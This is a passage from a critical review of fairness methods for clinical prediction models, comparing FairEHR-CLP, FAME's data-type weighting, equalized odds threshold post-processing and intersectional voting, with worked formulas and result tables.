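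Dropping the demographic fields probably reduces accuracy less than this comparison suggests, because FairEHR-CLP also had the contrastive loss and the gate. On the Stanford data, the researchers tested a version of their model without those two parts. Its average AUROC was 0.851 and its equalized odds gap was 4.7 percent, compared with 0.848 and 2.9 percent for the model without demographic fields. If the two models were otherwise similar, dropping the fields cut the gap by more than a third and barely changed the AUROC. Adding the loss and the gate back raised the AUROC to 0.886 and lowered the gap from 4.7 to 3.2 percent. These figures are averages over groups, so they don't show whether predictions improved for the worse-served patients.

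Training on the synthetic notes does little to reduce the model's reliance on demographic clues in the text. The researchers had already removed demographic indicators from the notes, and they told Llama 2 to preserve medical history, diagnoses and treatments. A paraphrase may replace a nurse's judgemental adjective, but it would keep "sickle cell disease" and probably the mention of a visiting husband.

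Changing age at random creates a different problem. Older patients are more likely to become delirious after surgery, so an 85-year-old has a higher risk than a 55-year-old with the same blood pressure. Pulling their vectors together discourages the model from using age, which is a real risk factor. The high AUROC suggests that the damage was limited.

### Giving more weight to the fairer data type

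FAME, the model that Hooman and colleagues designed, acts at the fusion step. It starts with equal weights for demographic fields, structured data and notes. After each pass through the training data, it calculates an EDDI for each data type and updates that type's weight:

new w_m = old w_m + γ × (largest EDDI − EDDI_m)

It then divides each weight by the sum of all three. The data type with the largest EDDI gets no increase, so its share falls. The table shows one update, using invented EDDI values and a step size γ of 0.5.

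| | EDDI | Old weight | Increase | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic fields | 0.06 | 0.333 | 0.00 | 0.324 |
| Structured data | 0.04 | 0.333 | 0.01 | 0.333 |
| Notes | 0.02 | 0.333 | 0.02 | 0.343 |

If the EDDI values stayed the same for 20 updates, the weights would be about 0.21, 0.33 and 0.46. The step size is 0.5 in the paper's main text and 1.0 in an appendix, which also limits each change to 0.05. FAME also has a learned gate for each number in the vectors and a training penalty on the combined model's EDDI.

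The weighting rule is poorly justified. FAME calculates EDDI for each data type from the predictions of small, untrained classifiers that use only that type. These predictions may have little to do with how fairly a trained model would use the data. For example, if an untrained classifier predicts survival for everyone, its error rate in each group is that group's death rate, and EDDI measures how much death rates differ. The rest of the network can also cancel a low weight by learning larger values for the vector that the weight multiplies.

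The table gives the results for death and ventilation, with disparities in percent. It leaves out length of stay because the near-perfect accuracy on that task suggests leakage.

| Method | Death: AUROC | Death: EDDI | Death: equalized odds gap | Ventilation: AUROC | Ventilation: EDDI | Ventilation: equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.93 | 1.39 | 6.91 | 0.83 | 3.11 | 6.93 |
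| Weighting rule without the gate | 0.92 | 1.66 | 7.00 | 0.88 | 4.96 | 7.17 |
| Full FAME | 0.94 | 0.44 | 4.25 | 0.84 | 2.77 | 0.55 |
| Demographic fields dropped | 0.90 | 0.79 | 5.80 | 0.78 | 1.29 | 2.58 |
| Adversarial training | 0.93 | 2.40 | 9.91 | 0.84 | 1.73 | 15.70 |
| FairEHR-CLP | 0.92 | 8.84 | 16.10 | 0.84 | 9.67 | 16.40 |

Without the gate, the weighting rule did slightly worse than plain averaging on both fairness measures for both outcomes. The gate without the weighting rule did worse still. Only the full model did better than plain averaging, and it is unclear why combining two parts that each increase disparities would reduce them. Chance may have contributed, since some groups had very few deaths.

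Hooman and colleagues report that FAME cut EDDI by 57 percent and the equalized odds gap by 76 percent compared with plain averaging. These figures average the percentage reductions for three outcomes. Without length of stay, the reductions are about 40 and 65 percent. The equalized odds reduction depends heavily on ventilation, which 90 percent of patients received under the paper's broad definition. A model that predicted ventilation for nearly everyone would have almost equal true positive and false positive rates in every group, but it would still have a noticeable EDDI if ventilation was more common in some groups. FAME's results show this pattern.

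EDDI is also part of FAME's weighting rule, its training penalty and the search for its settings, so a low EDDI is expected and the equalized odds gap is a better test. For predictions of death, that gap fell from 6.91 to 4.25 percent while the AUROC rose slightly, which is evidence against a general loss of performance. But the paper gives no error rates for individual groups, so it's unclear whether the worst-served patients benefited. Full FAME did much better than the version without the gate across ethnic groups, but slightly worse across age and insurance groups.

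During training, FAME's weight on the demographic fields fell steadily, while its weights on notes and structured data ended nearly equal. Much of FAME's benefit may therefore come from partly ignoring the demographic fields, which a developer can do by deleting them. All these results come from MIMIC-III. *MultiFair* (2025) takes a related approach, adjusting how strongly each data type and patient group influences training.

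### Why two papers disagree about the same methods

In the FAME paper, FairEHR-CLP had an EDDI of 8.84 percent when predicting death, compared with 0.79 percent for a model that dropped the demographic fields. In its own paper, FairEHR-CLP's EDDI never exceeded 5.2 percent. In both papers, dropping the fields left smaller disparities than FairEHR-CLP did. The results conflict on whether FairEHR-CLP and adversarial training are better than doing nothing. Both methods usually reduced disparities in Wang and colleagues' tests, but in the FAME paper they were usually less fair than plain averaging.

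Part of the difference arises because Wang and colleagues averaged signed EDDI values, which can cancel out, while Hooman and colleagues squared them first.

The published abstract describes the squared version as a root mean square, which does not match the formula in the FAME paper. Under the paper's formula, an EDDI of 8.84 percent with five groups implies that group error rates typically differ from an overall rate of 10 percent by about 18 percentage points. Under a root mean square, they would differ by about 8 points. The smaller figure is more plausible for a model with an AUROC of 0.92, though a badly chosen threshold could produce large errors even when a model ranks patients well.

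The formula can't fully explain the disagreement, because the papers also differ on the equalized odds gap, which involves no such cancelling. That gap was 16.10 percent for death in the FAME paper and at most 6.2 percent in the FairEHR-CLP paper. The patients also differed. For FairEHR-CLP, Wang and colleagues used 4,302 surgical patients from MIMIC-III, all at least 50 years old, while for FAME, Hooman and colleagues used 33,721 intensive care patients aged over 15. Death rates vary more across a wider age range, which makes equal error rates harder to achieve.

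Tuning may matter most. Hooman and colleagues describe a search for the best settings only for FAME. FairEHR-CLP also depends on good synthetic patients, and the FAME paper doesn't explain how its researchers generated them. In each paper, the researchers' own method had the best balance of accuracy and fairness, as often happens when researchers know one method better than its rivals. To settle the question, an independent team would need to tune every method equally and test them all on the same patients. Until then, the unfavorable 8.84 percent figure and the favorable results in FairEHR-CLP's own paper are both weak evidence of how well it works.

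### Setting different thresholds for different groups

Equalized odds post-processing changes how a model's scores become alerts without changing the model. It sets a separate threshold for each group so that true positive and false positive rates match across groups. Sometimes no pair of thresholds can do this, because the model ranks patients better in one group than in the other. The method then makes some decisions at random for the group whose patients are ranked better.

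For example, suppose that at a false positive rate of 10 percent, the model detects 80 percent of events in group A and 60 percent in group B. To bring A down to B's level, the hospital could ignore the model for 29 percent of A's patients and give a random tenth of them an alert. The true positive rate in group A becomes

0.71 × 80% + 0.29 × 10% = 60%

while the false positive rate stays at 10 percent. Equalized odds now holds, but the hospital misses 20 more events per 100 in group A, and nobody in group B is better off. Other matching points would detect more events in group B, but only with more false alarms, because a threshold cannot make the model rank B's patients any better.

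Chen and colleagues found that post-processing generally narrowed the gaps in true positive and true negative rates, by more than debiased word vectors did. It also lowered the AUROC, which they describe as a major cost for mortality prediction. Some of that loss is probably an effect of measurement. They applied the method to yes-or-no predictions, and for these the AUROC is just

(TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2

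because all patients with the same answer are tied. At a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent it is 0.85, even if the original scores had an AUROC above 0.9. When the researchers used the scores instead, both the loss of accuracy and the gain in fairness were smaller.

Post-processing sometimes made disparities worse. When patients were grouped by insurance, it widened the gap in true positive rates for the mortality model that used only measurements. The test data had 33 self-paying patients, and at the average death rate about four of them would have died. With so few deaths, a threshold that equalizes rates in one set of patients can easily fail to do so in another.

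A hospital that cares mainly about missed events can equalize only the true positive rates. It lowers the threshold for group B until the model detects 80 percent of events there too, and leaves group A's threshold unchanged. This directly helps the worse-served group but also causes more false alarms in it. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Either version requires the hospital to know each patient's group and use it openly in the decision.

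Separate thresholds for race and for sex may still leave a gap for, say, Black women. Sampath and colleagues addressed this in *Fairness at Every Intersection* by dividing emergency patients into four groups by race and sex and training a model on each of the six possible pairs of groups. The three models trained on a patient's own group vote alongside a general model. If they disagree, the method calculates

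score = h × share of votes for the outcome + (1 − h) × average predicted probability

With four voters, h can be 0.75. At a threshold of 0.5, the method then follows the majority and uses the average probability to break ties. Developers can lower the threshold for a group whose cases the models tend to miss.

The researchers report that this method reduced disparities across datasets and text encoders, although they had deliberately biased one of the two datasets. The vote can change a prediction only when the models disagree, so it can't correct the error if all of them miss a patient because nobody recorded the relevant symptom.
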